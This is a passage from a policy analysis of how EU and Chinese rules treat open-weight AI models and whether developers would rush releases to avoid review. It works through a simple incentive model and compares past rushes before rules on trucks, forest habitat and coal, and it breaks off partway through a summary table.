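The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that define this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. The provider must evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks to the EU, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that its model is a harmless exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so a developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 operations may still have these duties.

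The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Companies reserve computing power long before they use it, and the guidelines expect them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A company that commits in January to a run of 3 × 10^25 operations ending in June would have to notify the Commission by early February, months before it had finished weights to publish.

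This duty is the Act's strongest answer to early release, because even a developer that publishes early must first plan the model's training. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release openly, because compliance is harder to ensure after release.

A provider that has notified the Commission and met its other duties can publish without waiting for a reply, because notice does not give the Commission a veto. The Commission can later ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this does little once the weights are public. The notice period helps only if the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, uses the months before release to ask questions.

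### The open-source exemption

The Act excuses open models from the two documentation duties. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) notes that the guidelines clarify which models qualify. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. A model does not qualify if its licence allows only research or bars companies above a certain size, or if people must pay for it.

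A qualifying provider outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemptions save little work, since an open release already makes public much of what the documentation would contain, and they would rarely lead a company to give away a model it meant to sell.

All of these exemptions end when a model has systemic risk, so publishing the weights of such a model gives its developer no relief in Europe. The American framework reportedly exempts even very capable open models.

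### Developers outside the Union

Article 2 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether it is based in the Union or in a third country. The Act therefore covers both a Beijing laboratory and a Paris laboratory if they offer their models to Europeans, and a developer that moves abroad is still covered if it continues to do so.

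Publishing through a subsidiary also helps little. The duties depend on training compute, so a small company with a very large model has the same duties as a large company. A subsidiary with almost no revenue might face a lower maximum fine than its parent, but the maximum would still be €15 million. According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the 2026 amendments also make the AI Office solely responsible for supervising a system when the same provider, or a related one, made both the system and the model inside it. A group therefore cannot get two different supervisors by splitting a model and its product between two companies.

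A company might instead offer its model only outside the EU. If a customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the guidelines still treat the original developer as the provider. The developer avoids this only if it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU, including in products meant for the EU market. In that case, the company that built the product becomes the model's provider. Some developers have published open-weight models under licences that exclude the EU.

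### One open-weight model under the European rules

An imaginary company in Singapore, with no European office, trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10^25 operations. It plans to publish the weights in March 2027 on a public model-sharing site, under a licence that lets anyone do anything with them.

1. **Before training**, the company estimates the compute and sees that Heron will pass 10^25. Because it intends to let Europeans download the model, it must notify the Commission within two weeks.
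2. **Before release**, it must evaluate Heron and reduce the risks it finds. It must also prepare the documentation, the copyright policy and the training-data summary, and appoint a representative in the EU. Its permissive licence excuses it from none of this, because Heron has systemic risk.
3. **On the day of release**, the upload places Heron on the EU market, wherever the site's servers are. The company gets no extra time, since the cut-off passed in August 2025.
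4. **After release**, it must report serious incidents. If it ignored all these duties, the Commission could fine it and ask it to take the files down. Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Europe would be difficult, and the copies would remain in use.

If Heron had needed only 5 × 10^24 operations, the company would normally need only the copyright policy and the summary. If it had released the larger model on August 1, 2025, it could have skipped the second step at the time and would have until August 2027 to comply.

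Now suppose Heron's licence excludes the EU. A Dutch firm that builds the model into a customer-service product and sells it in Europe becomes the provider. It then owes the notification, evaluations and documentation for a model it did not train, and the developer need not help. Few firms would accept that, so the clause would probably keep Heron out of most European products. But if a private person in Lyon ignores the licence and downloads the weights at home, nobody owes provider duties, and criminals would ignore the licence too. So the exclusion reduces the Singapore company's legal burden far more than it reduces the danger to Europeans.

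The guidelines require a clear exclusion, but they leave unclear whether a sentence in a licence is enough when Europeans can still download the files from the sharing site.

### China's filing rules and published weights

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to organisations that use generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, providers test a chatbot's answers, including on forbidden political subjects, and wait for the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, to accept the filing before they launch it, so the process works much like an approval rule for public chatbots.

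The measures do not mention weights. They count access through a programming interface (API) as a service, but exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the mainland public. On a literal reading, a laboratory that only posts model files does not have to file, while a company that runs those files as a chatbot for Chinese users does. The measures do not directly settle whether the regulator could treat publication itself as a service.

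Developers nevertheless have a commercial reason to file. A 2024 Chinese technical standard directed companies that build services on someone else's foundation model to choose one already on file with the authorities. An open model without a filing would therefore be hard for Chinese businesses to use in public products. This incentive does not slow a release aimed at foreign users.

In *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reported in July that analysts thought China might soon tighten its rules because its open models were closing the gap with the leaders. The same month, Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open source but also to keep AI secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two aims.

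### China's draft export controls of October 2026

The first formal move came on October 16, 2026, when China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until November 15. The financial news outlet Caixin (财新网) reported in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) that the restrictions would cover models with more than two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.

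According to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article by an account linked to state media, the draft would also ban the export of models of any size trained on data that China classes as "core" and restrict those trained on "important" data.

According to China's Ministry of Commerce, overseas business counts as an export if it moves restricted technology out of China, as reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* by the state news agency Xinhua (谢 and 黄, 2026).

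| How a Chinese company supplies a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Hosted access through an API, app or website | Outside export control |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside export control |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Open release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on a foreign customer's machines | Ordinary export licence needed |
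| Technology already public through open release or papers | Outside export control |

The ministry describes the automatic licence as close to "file and export". It would notify officials of an open release but would not ordinarily delay it, and nothing in the published explanations requires a safety test first. China's draft does not restrict hosted services, because their weights stay in the country. It does control transfers of weights, but open release, the hardest kind to reverse, would be among the easiest to get licensed.

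The draft may therefore reward publication. A Chinese company that wants to install a restricted model at a foreign bank would need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. If it published the weights under an automatic licence instead, the bank could download them, and the technology would then be public and outside the controls. The announcement sets no deadline for publication, so the exemption would apparently still cover weights published after the rules begin. But a company that published would lose exclusive sales, and officials could change the conditions if they saw firms doing this.

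The final revised list has a start date, but the ministries have limited the scope for rushing exports out before then. Since October 16, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before exporting them, and this duty lasts until the list takes effect. It also covers exports that had begun but were not complete.

The announcement does not specify whether publishing weights requires registration. It covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, which an open licence arguably does. However, exporters are asked to identify the recipient and the expected value when they register, and an open release has neither a known recipient nor a price. The state-linked account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, had registered and then completed both open releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan,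 2026) relayed the account's message that companies could carry on with business as usual. These reports suggest that open releases go through registration, but they do not show which of the two activities the companies had to register.

The draft is also unclear about how it would treat models with the most dangerous abilities. It would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology that helps find software vulnerabilities, but a general-purpose model may be good at both. If officials treated such a model as banned technology, the automatic licence for open release might not be available, and the draft could become a barrier to publication.

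*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion piece published in The Straits Times a week after the announcement, argued that Beijing was not stopping open releases but was showing that it could. For now, a Chinese developer that published early would avoid only a simple filing. A developer that expected Beijing to withdraw the automatic licence would have more reason to hurry, but would also have to consider how officials might treat a company that rushed. DeepSeek has become more cautious on its own initiative. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that the company's December 2026 policy requires separate internal approvals for hosted and open releases.

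## When publishing first pays: the incentive worked out

By publishing before a review, a developer avoids delay, paperwork and the risk of refusal, but it may have to release a less finished model or give up income from a closed one. A rule can therefore reward early release without changing any developer's plans. A short calculation can compare the gains and losses. Its numbers are illustrative, and the unit could be millions of dollars or any other measure of a release's value to the developer.

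### Publishing now or waiting for review

Suppose a government announces that from next year nobody may release a powerful model without approval, and a developer has a model that is nearly ready. Let V be the value of the finished model, D the cost of the delay, C the cost of the paperwork and r the chance of refusal. The developer pays for the paperwork whatever happens, but it earns the model's value, less the cost of the delay, only if the regulator approves. On average:

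Value of waiting = (1 − r) × (V − D) − C

If the developer publishes before the start date, it earns U, the value of the unfinished model, minus L, the cost of any duties that the new rule places on earlier releases:

Value of publishing early = U − L

If a finished model is worth 100, delay costs 10, paperwork costs 5 and the chance of refusal is 15%, the expected value of waiting is 0.85 × 90 − 5 = 71.5. If the unfinished model is worth 80 today, the developer does better to publish it, even though finishing it would add 20 to its value.

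| Situation | Publishing early | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% refusal, delay 10, paperwork 5; no duties on earlier releases | 80 | 71.5 | Publish early |
| Same review, but earlier releases bear duties costing 20 | 60 | 71.5 | Wait |
| 3% refusal, delay 5, paperwork 2; no duties on earlier releases | 80 | 90.15 | Wait |

In the slow review, the developer loses 28.5 of the model's value, and the risk of refusal accounts for 13.5 of that. If the regulator refused one model in twenty, with the same delay and paperwork, waiting would be worth 80.5, slightly more than publishing first.

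The duties on earlier releases need to cost only a little more than 8.5 to make waiting the better choice, provided the developer expects the government to enforce them. If they cost 20, waiting is better only if the developer puts the chance of enforcement above about 43%. A company with no assets in the regulator's territory might put the chance much lower.

No American or European rule now in force lets an official veto a release in advance, so r is close to zero. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could post its transparency report on the same day as the weights, so D would be small too. Publishing the unfinished model would then be justified only if the paperwork alone cost more than 20. But a developer whose model is finished a week before the start date gives up almost nothing by publishing at once, so even a small saving is reason to do it. A rule without a veto is therefore more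 likely to bring releases forward by days or weeks than to make developers publish unfinished work.

### When developers expect a ban

The comparison changes if developers think review will lead to a ban on publishing weights. Let b be the chance that a ban arrives before the model is released, and suppose that a banned model earns nothing. The value of waiting then falls to (1 − b) times its earlier amount. If b is 12%, waiting for even the quick review is worth 79.3, less than the 80 from publishing the unfinished model. A lenient review can therefore lead developers to publish early if they expect much stricter rules to follow.

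The right to publish resembles a financial option, which its holder can use at any time until it expires. Waiting usually has some value, since the developer may find a fault in the model or see what its rivals release, but the risk that a ban will end the right to publish makes waiting less attractive. Suppose that six more months of work would raise the model's value from 80 to 100, ignoring the cost of review. The developer should wait only if the chance of a ban in those months is below 20%, or about 3.7% a month. If it could still earn 50 from hosted access after a ban, that limit would rise to 40%.

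### An exemption for open weights

The same calculation applies to a rule that requires review of closed models but exempts open ones, as the August 2026 framework reportedly does. A developer compares the value of its closed model after review with the value of publishing the weights without review. Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, each face a delay costing 4, paperwork costing 5 and a 15% chance of refusal.

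| Company | Closed, without review | Closed, after review | Open, exempt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100 | 76.6 | 30 | Stays closed |
| Birch | 40 | 25.6 | 35 | Switches to open |

Alder would lose more than half its income by switching, so it would stay closed despite the exemption. Birch would earn 40 from a closed model and 35 from an open one, so it was already close to indifferent. Any company that earns 40 from a closed model would switch if it could earn between 25.6 and 40 from an open one. If it could earn less than that, it would stay closed, and if it could earn more, it would publish the weights even without the exemption. Exemptions of this kind therefore mainly change the decisions of companies that would lose little by switching.

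If there were no chance of refusal, Birch would earn 31 by going through review, and it would still switch to an open model. But a company that could earn 30 from an open model would stay closed if review were purely voluntary, and would switch if it expected a 15% chance of refusal. So it matters whether developers think the voluntary American scheme works as a licence in practice.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, treat openness as a scale. A regulator picks the point at which a model counts as open-source, and a developer below that point pays a fixed regulatory cost. Opening a model replaces sales with gains in reputation. They find that, without regulation, developers generally prefer to stay closed as the initial performance of their models rises, which suggests that an exemption would have the least effect on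 the strongest models. They also show that a developer's best choice may be to open a model just enough to meet the regulator's threshold.

The simple calculation leaves out the value that review can add. In *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) ask whether a regulator's approval affects consumers' confidence in a product as well as the product's safety. If a federal test made customers willing to pay Birch about 11 more for its closed model, Birch would gain nothing by switching. Some open-weight developers expected this effect when they complained that closed models would look "government-approved".

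### Fleischer on regulatory arbitrage

The exemption and the affiliate route are both forms of regulatory arbitrage. The legal scholar Victor Fleischer, who set out a general theory of the practice, argues that it changes who bears the cost of regulation and weakens the rule of law (abstract reproduced in TaxProf Blog, *Fleischer*, 2010). Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, recounts Fleischer's example of a company that would be better governed if it incorporated in Delaware but chooses Bermuda to save tax. The move is rational as long as the tax saving exceeds the extra cost.

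Fleischer lists five limits on arbitrage: rules against avoidance, the cost of restructuring, lawyers' professional reputations, their ethics, and the political capital a company uses up. He thought the professional and ethical limits were weak in practice. Restructuring costs affect the affiliate route, since a subsidiary that trains a model needs staff, computing contracts and perhaps its own brand, but they hardly affect a developer that simply releases a model earlier.

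In ordinary financial arbitrage, traders buy a good where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which pushes the two prices together. Partnoy (2019) points out in *The Law of Two Prices* that regulatory arbitrage does not close the gap it exploits. Even if a hundred developers had already used an open-weight exemption, it would be just as useful to the next developer until lawmakers changed the rule.

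Pollman adds what she calls social licence, the public's tolerance of how a business operates. London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017, partly because the company had used software to evade regulators elsewhere. Uber regained a licence the next year, for a shorter term and with conditions. But social licence restrains a company only if the public notices the arbitrage and dislikes it, and people may be more grateful than critical when a developer publishes a free model.

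Technology companies can also design a product so that nobody is able to comply. The makers of Gnutella, a music-sharing network, gave it no owner, hoping to avoid the legal problems that ended its rival Napster. Copyright holders had nobody in control to sue, but the network was unstable and slow. After a lawsuit in the Netherlands, the founders of Kazaa, a successor that performed better, sold it to a company in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. Published weights have Gnutella's legal advantage without its technical weakness, because a downloaded model runs as well as the original.

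### The green paradox

The best-known theory of rushes to act before a rule takes effect comes from climate economics. *Public policies against global warming* (Sinn 2008) starts with an oil owner who can sell a barrel today and invest the money, or leave the oil in the ground and sell it later. Ignoring the cost of extraction, the owner is indifferent when the price of oil rises at the interest rate. If a rival might seize the oilfield, the owner will wait only if the price rises fast enough to cover both the interest and that risk. With interest at 5% a year and a 10% yearly risk of seizure, the price would have to rise by 15% a year. Likewise, a developer who might later be banned from publishing weights will wait only if the gain from waiting covers that risk.

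Expected taxes can have the same effect. A constant tax on profits does not affect when an owner sells, because the government takes the same share in any year. But if owners expect the tax to rise, they sell sooner, so a policy meant to slow global warming could speed it up. Sinn called this the green paradox. Grandfathering older AI models resembles an abrupt tax rise. A rule that burdened all models equally, regardless of release date, would resemble a constant tax and give developers no reason to hurry.

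The size of the effect depends on costs. If oil is expensive to extract, an owner has less to gain by hurrying, and a slowly rising sales tax may even delay extraction. Sinn put the average production cost of crude oil at about 15% of its price in 2006. A finished AI model costs almost nothing to publish, so it resembles oil with no extraction cost, the case in which a rising tax speeds up sales the most. An unfinished model still needs work, so its developer has less reason to hurry.

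The paradox applies best to developers with little income to lose, because an oil owner who sells early is still paid for the oil, while a developer that gives its weights away is not paid for them.

The evidence on oil is also mixed. Sinn cites Bohn and Deacon (2000), who found that political risk may slow extraction because it discourages investment in exploration and equipment, but that frequent coups or constitutional changes tended to speed it up. Sinn suggested that these results could still support his theory, though that depends on his reading of which owners felt threatened. His later restatement, *The Green Paradox* (2015), claimed only that climate policies could backfire by speeding up extraction. For open-weight models, the threat of a ban might hurry the release of models that already exist and discourage companies from training new ones, so the number of open models might rise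 or fall over several years.

In Sinn's analysis, an oilfield owner who fears seizure extracts too quickly for two reasons. The owner treats seizure as a loss, although for society as a whole it only changes who owns the field, and ignores the damage that burning the oil does to everyone else. Similarly, a developer that fears a ban counts its own lost income and may ignore the harm that others could do with its model. But publishing weights can also bring public benefits that the developer does not count, such as safety research, so an early release is not always a loss to society.

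### Which developers would avoid review

In practice, the chance of refusal depends on which developers apply, though the simple calculation treats it as fixed. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting model approval as a game between a firm that knows something about its product's quality and a regulator that knows less. The firm can run up to two public experiments, submit the product, or withdraw it. It pays for each experiment and for submitting. It earns the product's value if the regulator approves, and nothing if the regulator refuses or the firm withdraws.

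Firms and the regulator both want good products on the market, but the regulator sets a higher standard. Often it cannot distinguish a product just above that standard from one just below it. It then rejects enough of these doubtful submissions that firms with weaker products gain nothing by submitting early. Much of the screening therefore happens before the regulator decides. In the American drug data that Carpenter and Ting gathered, developers had submitted only about one in six of the drugs they had tested on people, and had abandoned the others or left them unresolved.

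This deterrence depends on withdrawal being worth nothing. An American drug company cannot lawfully sell a new medicine without the regulator's approval, but an AI developer might publish weights before an approval rule begins. Suppose two developers each have an unfinished model worth 80 now and 100 when finished. Review would delay release, lowering the finished model's value by 10, and the paperwork would cost 5. One developer privately expects a 3% chance of refusal, so waiting is worth 82.3 and it submits its model. The other knows that its model gives dangerous answers and expects a 40% chance of refusal, so waiting is worth only 49 and it publishes early.

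The regulator would then see mostly safe models and approve nearly all of them. Its low refusal rate might make the review look unnecessary, even though the most dangerous models had avoided it. This might not happen, because an ability that worries a regulator can also make a model profitable. A model that is good at finding security holes is valuable to software companies, and its developer may prefer to sell access to it rather than publish its weights.

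Making review cheaper has mixed effects. In Carpenter and Ting's game, the regulator treats an expensive submission as a sign that the firm is confident in its product. Cheaper submission removes that sign, so the regulator approves fewer bad products but refuses more good ones. Reducing paperwork would save developers money but might raise their chance of refusal. Carpenter and Ting's drug data partly support the prediction of fewer bad approvals, because shorter approval times went with fewer of them on one measure of error. They note that other changes over the same years, such as better ways to detect hazards, could explain this.

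### Race to the bottom or race to the top

If developers can choose where to publish, governments may compete to attract them. Critics of free trade warn of a race to the bottom, in which countries weaken protections to keep companies from leaving. The Federalist Society's *Domestic Regulation and International Trade* (2000) sets out this claim and questions it. The legal scholars Erin O'Hara and Larry Ribstein, cited in Beylin's (2020) work on financial firms that relocate, defend choice of law. They argue that companies' choices can improve the law over time, because inefficient rules end up governing fewer people. That argument is weakest where a rule protects people outside the company, because a developer that escapes a safety review saves its whole cost while most of the added danger falls on others.

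Access to a large market can create the opposite incentive. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, because California's strict limits on car exhaust spread to other states. Car makers that wanted to sell in California had to build cleaner cars, which made it easier for other states to adopt the same limits. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide without any treaty. Bradford argues that this happens when the market is large, the regulator is strict and able to enforce its rules, the people it protects cannot easily move, and companies find it cheaper to make one version of a product than several.

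Open weights meet only some of these conditions. A developer trains and tests a model once, so safety tests done for Europe help users everywhere. But a developer can easily exclude Europe by adding a clause to its licence, without making a second version of the model.

A developer's European income also affects whether it stays in the market. A closed developer that earns 25 of its 100 in Europe would accept European duties costing up to 25 rather than leave. An open-weight developer that earns only 2 there would leave if the duties cost 3, unless it also sold Europeans something else, such as cloud computing. The Brussels effect is therefore probably weaker for open-weight models than for hosted services.

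Pollman notes that companies rarely choose one law in isolation, because it comes with other laws and with the investors, skilled workers and brand value that a place provides. A developer that wants to move must consider all of these. Facebook avoided much of this problem in 2018 by changing its terms of service before the EU's data protection law took effect. The change transferred responsibility for the data of 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish office to its American headquarters. An AI developer would find it much harder to move its engineers and computing power, but it could leave them at home and publish through a foreign partner.

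### Profit, beliefs and notice

The calculation assumes that developers seek only profit. Some publish models because they value openness or want academic credit, and national prestige may matter to a state-supported laboratory. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions from 2023 to early 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run open models themselves. Some users saw the release of weights as a way to pre-empt legislation and make enforcement pointless. These were mostly users' opinions, so they do not show that developers publish for this reason, but a developer who agreed would see a further benefit in releasing early.

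A cautious developer would count the harm that an irreversible release might do. In the first example, publishing early is worth 8.5 more than waiting. If the developer valued that harm at 10, early release would be worth only 70, which is 1.5 less than waiting, so it would wait. When the financial gap is this small, a company's own values can determine whether it publishes early.

The calculation also assumes that developers know the rule in advance. The text of the August framework is secret, so they cannot calculate their response to it with much confidence. The June directive to Anthropic came too suddenly for anyone to prepare. A rule announced without notice cannot cause a rush to publish before it takes effect, but it can make developers think more sudden orders are likely, which increases b and encourages them to publish other models sooner.

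When a government gives notice, it mostly affects models already close to completion. A year, as under the EU's AI Act, may be long enough to train another model, but a month is only long enough to release a nearly finished one early. China's registration duty began on the day the government announced its draft export controls, which left exporters no time to act first.

Developers act on the chance of refusal they expect, which may differ from the true chance. They have no past decisions by a new regulator on which to base an estimate, so their estimates are least reliable just before an approval rule begins, when developers can still avoid review by publishing. Developers that expected the regulator to refuse 15% of models might already have published, even if it later refused only 3%.

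## Measured rushes ahead of new rules in other fields

Economists have measured what people did before new limits on trucks, forests and coal took effect. Some acted early, mostly by doing sooner what they would have done anyway, but estimates vary widely even for a single rule.

The largest reported rush is also the one with the weakest evidence. In 1999, after regulators in North Carolina proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands, landowners reportedly drained 15 to 20 times a normal year's area in a few months. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) cites a newspaper report for that figure. The studies that compare actual behaviour with an estimate of what would have happened without the rule find smaller effects.

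### Heavy trucks before the 2007 emission standard

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut its limits on soot and nitrogen oxides from diesel truck engines by 90% or more, starting with model year 2007. The EPA expected a new truck to cost $3,230 more to buy and $4,600 more to run over its life, while industry analysts expected surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. The limits did not apply to trucks already on the road, so a haulage company could avoid these costs by buying early.

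*Anticipation and environmental regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018) estimated that companies bought 31,164 extra trucks before the standard took effect, about two months' normal sales. Using monthly US sales of the heaviest trucks from 1991 to 2015, the researchers predicted each month's sales from economic output, oil prices, the season and the year. They then compared actual sales with these predictions around July 2007, which they took as the start date. Sales were about 4,450 a month above the prediction in the seven months before July, and about 5,200 a month below it in the seven months after. They put the environmental damage from the extra trucks at up to $118 million over the trucks' lifetimes, or roughly $3,800 each.

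The estimate has no comparison group. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins rejected Canada and Mexico because both adopted similar standards at about the same time, and rejected American cars because oil prices and the economy affect car sales differently. Oil prices were also moving sharply in 2007. When they shortened the study period from seven months to five, the monthly excess before the standard fell to about 2,250, and with six months it rose to about 7,400. Adjusting for each year's average also means that the method mostly compares the months of 2007 with one another, so a steady fall in sales through 2007, for any reason, would look like a rush before July and a slump after it. But they report a similar result when they leave 2007 out of the first step of the calculation.

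Freeman, Robo and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales*, studied the same rule for three environmental groups. They compared medium and heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, which the rule did not cover, and treated January 2007 as the rule's start date. Sales of medium and heavy trucks were 38% above the expected level in the second half of 2006, but not significantly below it in the first half of 2007. They argue that a true rush only shifts sales earlier, so a slump must follow. Because they found no significant slump, they concluded that something else had probably raised sales in 2006.

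Their test may be too strict. *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) reported that dealers had stocked up on trucks with the older engines. Sales figures count deliveries to customers, so dealers selling that stock could have kept sales up for months after January. Freeman and colleagues did find lower sales of the heaviest trucks in the second half of 2007, but they suggest that this reflected the approaching recession, since companies often stop buying trucks before one begins. The stock of older trucks also does not explain why production did not fall in early 2007.

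Other estimates of early buying range from none to 119,000 of the heaviest trucks. Smith and Lockridge reported that analysts estimated about 55,000. Most of the variation comes from differences in the start date, the period examined and the method of predicting normal sales. It is reasonable to conclude that some companies bought early, but not to rely on any one number.

Results for other truck rules also conflict. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before an earlier standard took effect in October 2002. Freeman and colleagues found sales 21% below the expected level over the same months. They also found no rush before the 2010 or 2014 rules. The 2014 rule cut fuel use, so buyers had less reason to avoid the new trucks.

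Buying early also costs money. At 8% interest, buying a $100,000 truck six months early costs about $4,000, roughly half of what the EPA expected a buyer to save. Buying it a year early costs $8,000, which cancels the saving unless the truck earns extra money in the meantime. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins add that each extra truck lowers freight prices, so companies gain less as more of them buy early. The head of Knight Transportation, a large American trucking company, later called the 2006 buying a disaster, according to Sturgess (2008).

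### Trees cut before woodpeckers arrive

The American Endangered Species Act can stop a landowner from cutting trees where a protected bird lives, but it does not restrict an owner whose forest has none, even if birds nearby may soon move in. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests mainly in old pines, and under the 1985 guidelines a single colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. An owner with old pines therefore had a reason to cut them before any woodpeckers arrived.

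Lueck and Michael describe a calculation much like the one for AI developers. Cutting early pays if the chance of restrictions, multiplied by the loss they would cause, exceeds the cost of cutting too soon. For an owner who expects a 10% chance of losing $200,000, cutting early pays if it costs less than $20,000.

They tested this with government surveys of 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. For each plot, they counted the woodpecker colonies nearby and controlled for the age, type and value of the trees. A 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1% chance of harvest during the period. With 171 colonies within 15 miles, the average for the area with the most birds, the chance was 50.9%. They estimate that early cutting removed about 5,000 to 15,000 acres of habitat, enough for 25 to 76 colonies in ideal conditions. For comparison, the state's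 Sandhills region had 371 active colonies in 1990.

The main weakness of Lueck and Michael's study is that it compares places rather than dates. The government had listed the woodpecker as endangered in 1970, so the data do not show behaviour before and after an announcement. Forests near many colonies may also differ in ways the surveys did not record. The effect was statistically significant for colonies within 10 or 15 miles but not within 5, perhaps because some of the closest owners could no longer legally cut. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang 2004), a separate study of the same bird, also found that owners near its habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear the whole stand when they did.

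The study also gives evidence of threshold avoidance, in which people stay just below the point that triggers a rule. The birds usually nest in pines more than 70 years old, though they sometimes use trees of 40 to 70 years, so an owner who always cuts at 40 is unlikely to attract a colony. Forests near many colonies were about three years younger at harvest than those near few. Lueck and Michael think it is more likely that a few owners cut much sooner than that everyone cut slightly sooner. If one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years.

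A developer could likewise train a model with slightly less computing power than a rule's threshold. A forest that never grows old is worth less to the birds and to owners who enjoy it, but a model trained with just under 10^26 operations may be nearly as capable as one trained with just over. A developer may therefore give up less by staying under a compute threshold than some landowners gave up by avoiding the woodpecker rules.

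Early cutting seems to have faded when the rules became less threatening. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a draft paper by Lueck and Michael (2004), examined 530 landowners between 1993 and 1997 and found little sign of it. By then the government had relaxed enforcement and begun to offer Safe Harbor agreements. According to News From The States, an owner under these agreements maintains a base number of birds and may remove the nesting trees of any that arrive later, after giving 60 days' notice. However, the later survey recorded less about the timber, so it might have missed a small effect.

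In the 1990s data, owners who sold pine needles for garden mulch did not cut their trees early. They could keep selling needles after the birds moved in. Similarly, an AI developer that feared a ban on publishing weights could have less reason to rush a release if it could still sell hosted access under the ban.

Fear of new restrictions could still prompt landowners to cut trees. In 2006 the government told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, a small North Carolina city, that it was mapping woodpecker habitat. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) reported that landowners responded by felling mature pines. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss* reported that 368 cutting permits had been issued there since February, mostly because of fear of federal rules. Without the number for a normal year, it is unclear how many owners would have cut their trees anyway.

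### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

The Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide from American power plants, gave companies more than four years' notice. President George H. W. Bush signed the law in November 1990, and the limits began to apply to the dirtiest plants in January 1995. Under the green paradox theory, mine owners should have sold more coal before the limits took effect, especially high-sulphur coal, and pollution should have risen.

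Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) tested this in *Should we be worried about the green paradox?*, which they describe as the first empirical study of the theory. They used monthly records of coal deliveries to power plants from 1986 to 1994 to see whether coal use rose at plants that would face the limits in 1995. They compared these plants with others in the same states, most of which already had stricter federal limits.

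| Prediction | What Di Maria and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Coal becomes cheaper after the announcement | Prices for immediate delivery were 9% lower in 1990–92 than in 1987–89 |
| Power plants burn more coal | No overall increase, but plants that bought much of their coal without long-term contracts did buy more |
| Plants switch to dirtier coal | No; plants facing the 1995 limits bought cleaner coal from 1991 |

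Mine owners seem to have been keen to sell, but most power plants could not use much more coal. Many already ran close to full capacity, and long-term contracts, often lasting about ten years, fixed most of their supply. Expanding a plant to use cheap coal for four years would also have made little sense. But plants that bought more than 40% of their coal for immediate delivery increased their purchases by roughly 14% to 17% relative to other plants facing the 1995 limits.

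The price result is less certain than the others because there was no unaffected coal market to compare against. Prices for immediate delivery had also fallen sharply in 1987 and 1989, before the law passed, so other causes may explain part of the 9% drop.

Some states required plants to submit their compliance plans for approval before the limits began. Plants in those states reduced the sulphur in their coal more than plants elsewhere did. Di Maria and colleagues think the extra scrutiny made these companies more cautious. The EU's requirement for early notice of the largest AI models might encourage similar caution.

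### When rushes are large

These cases suggest that a large rush is most likely when a rule is worth avoiding, people know roughly when it will begin, and they can act early, at little cost, to acquire something lasting that they can keep exempt. Nobody has tested these conditions together, and four cases are too few to show which matters most.

| Case | Date known | Lasting asset | Early movers exempt | Cost of acting early | Response |
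|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wetlands, 1999 | Proposal public | Drained land | Probably | Probably low | 15 to 20 times a normal year's drainage, according to a newspaper |
| Trucks, 2007 | Yes | Trucks that last for years | Yes | Moderate | Estimates from 0 to 119,000 trucks |
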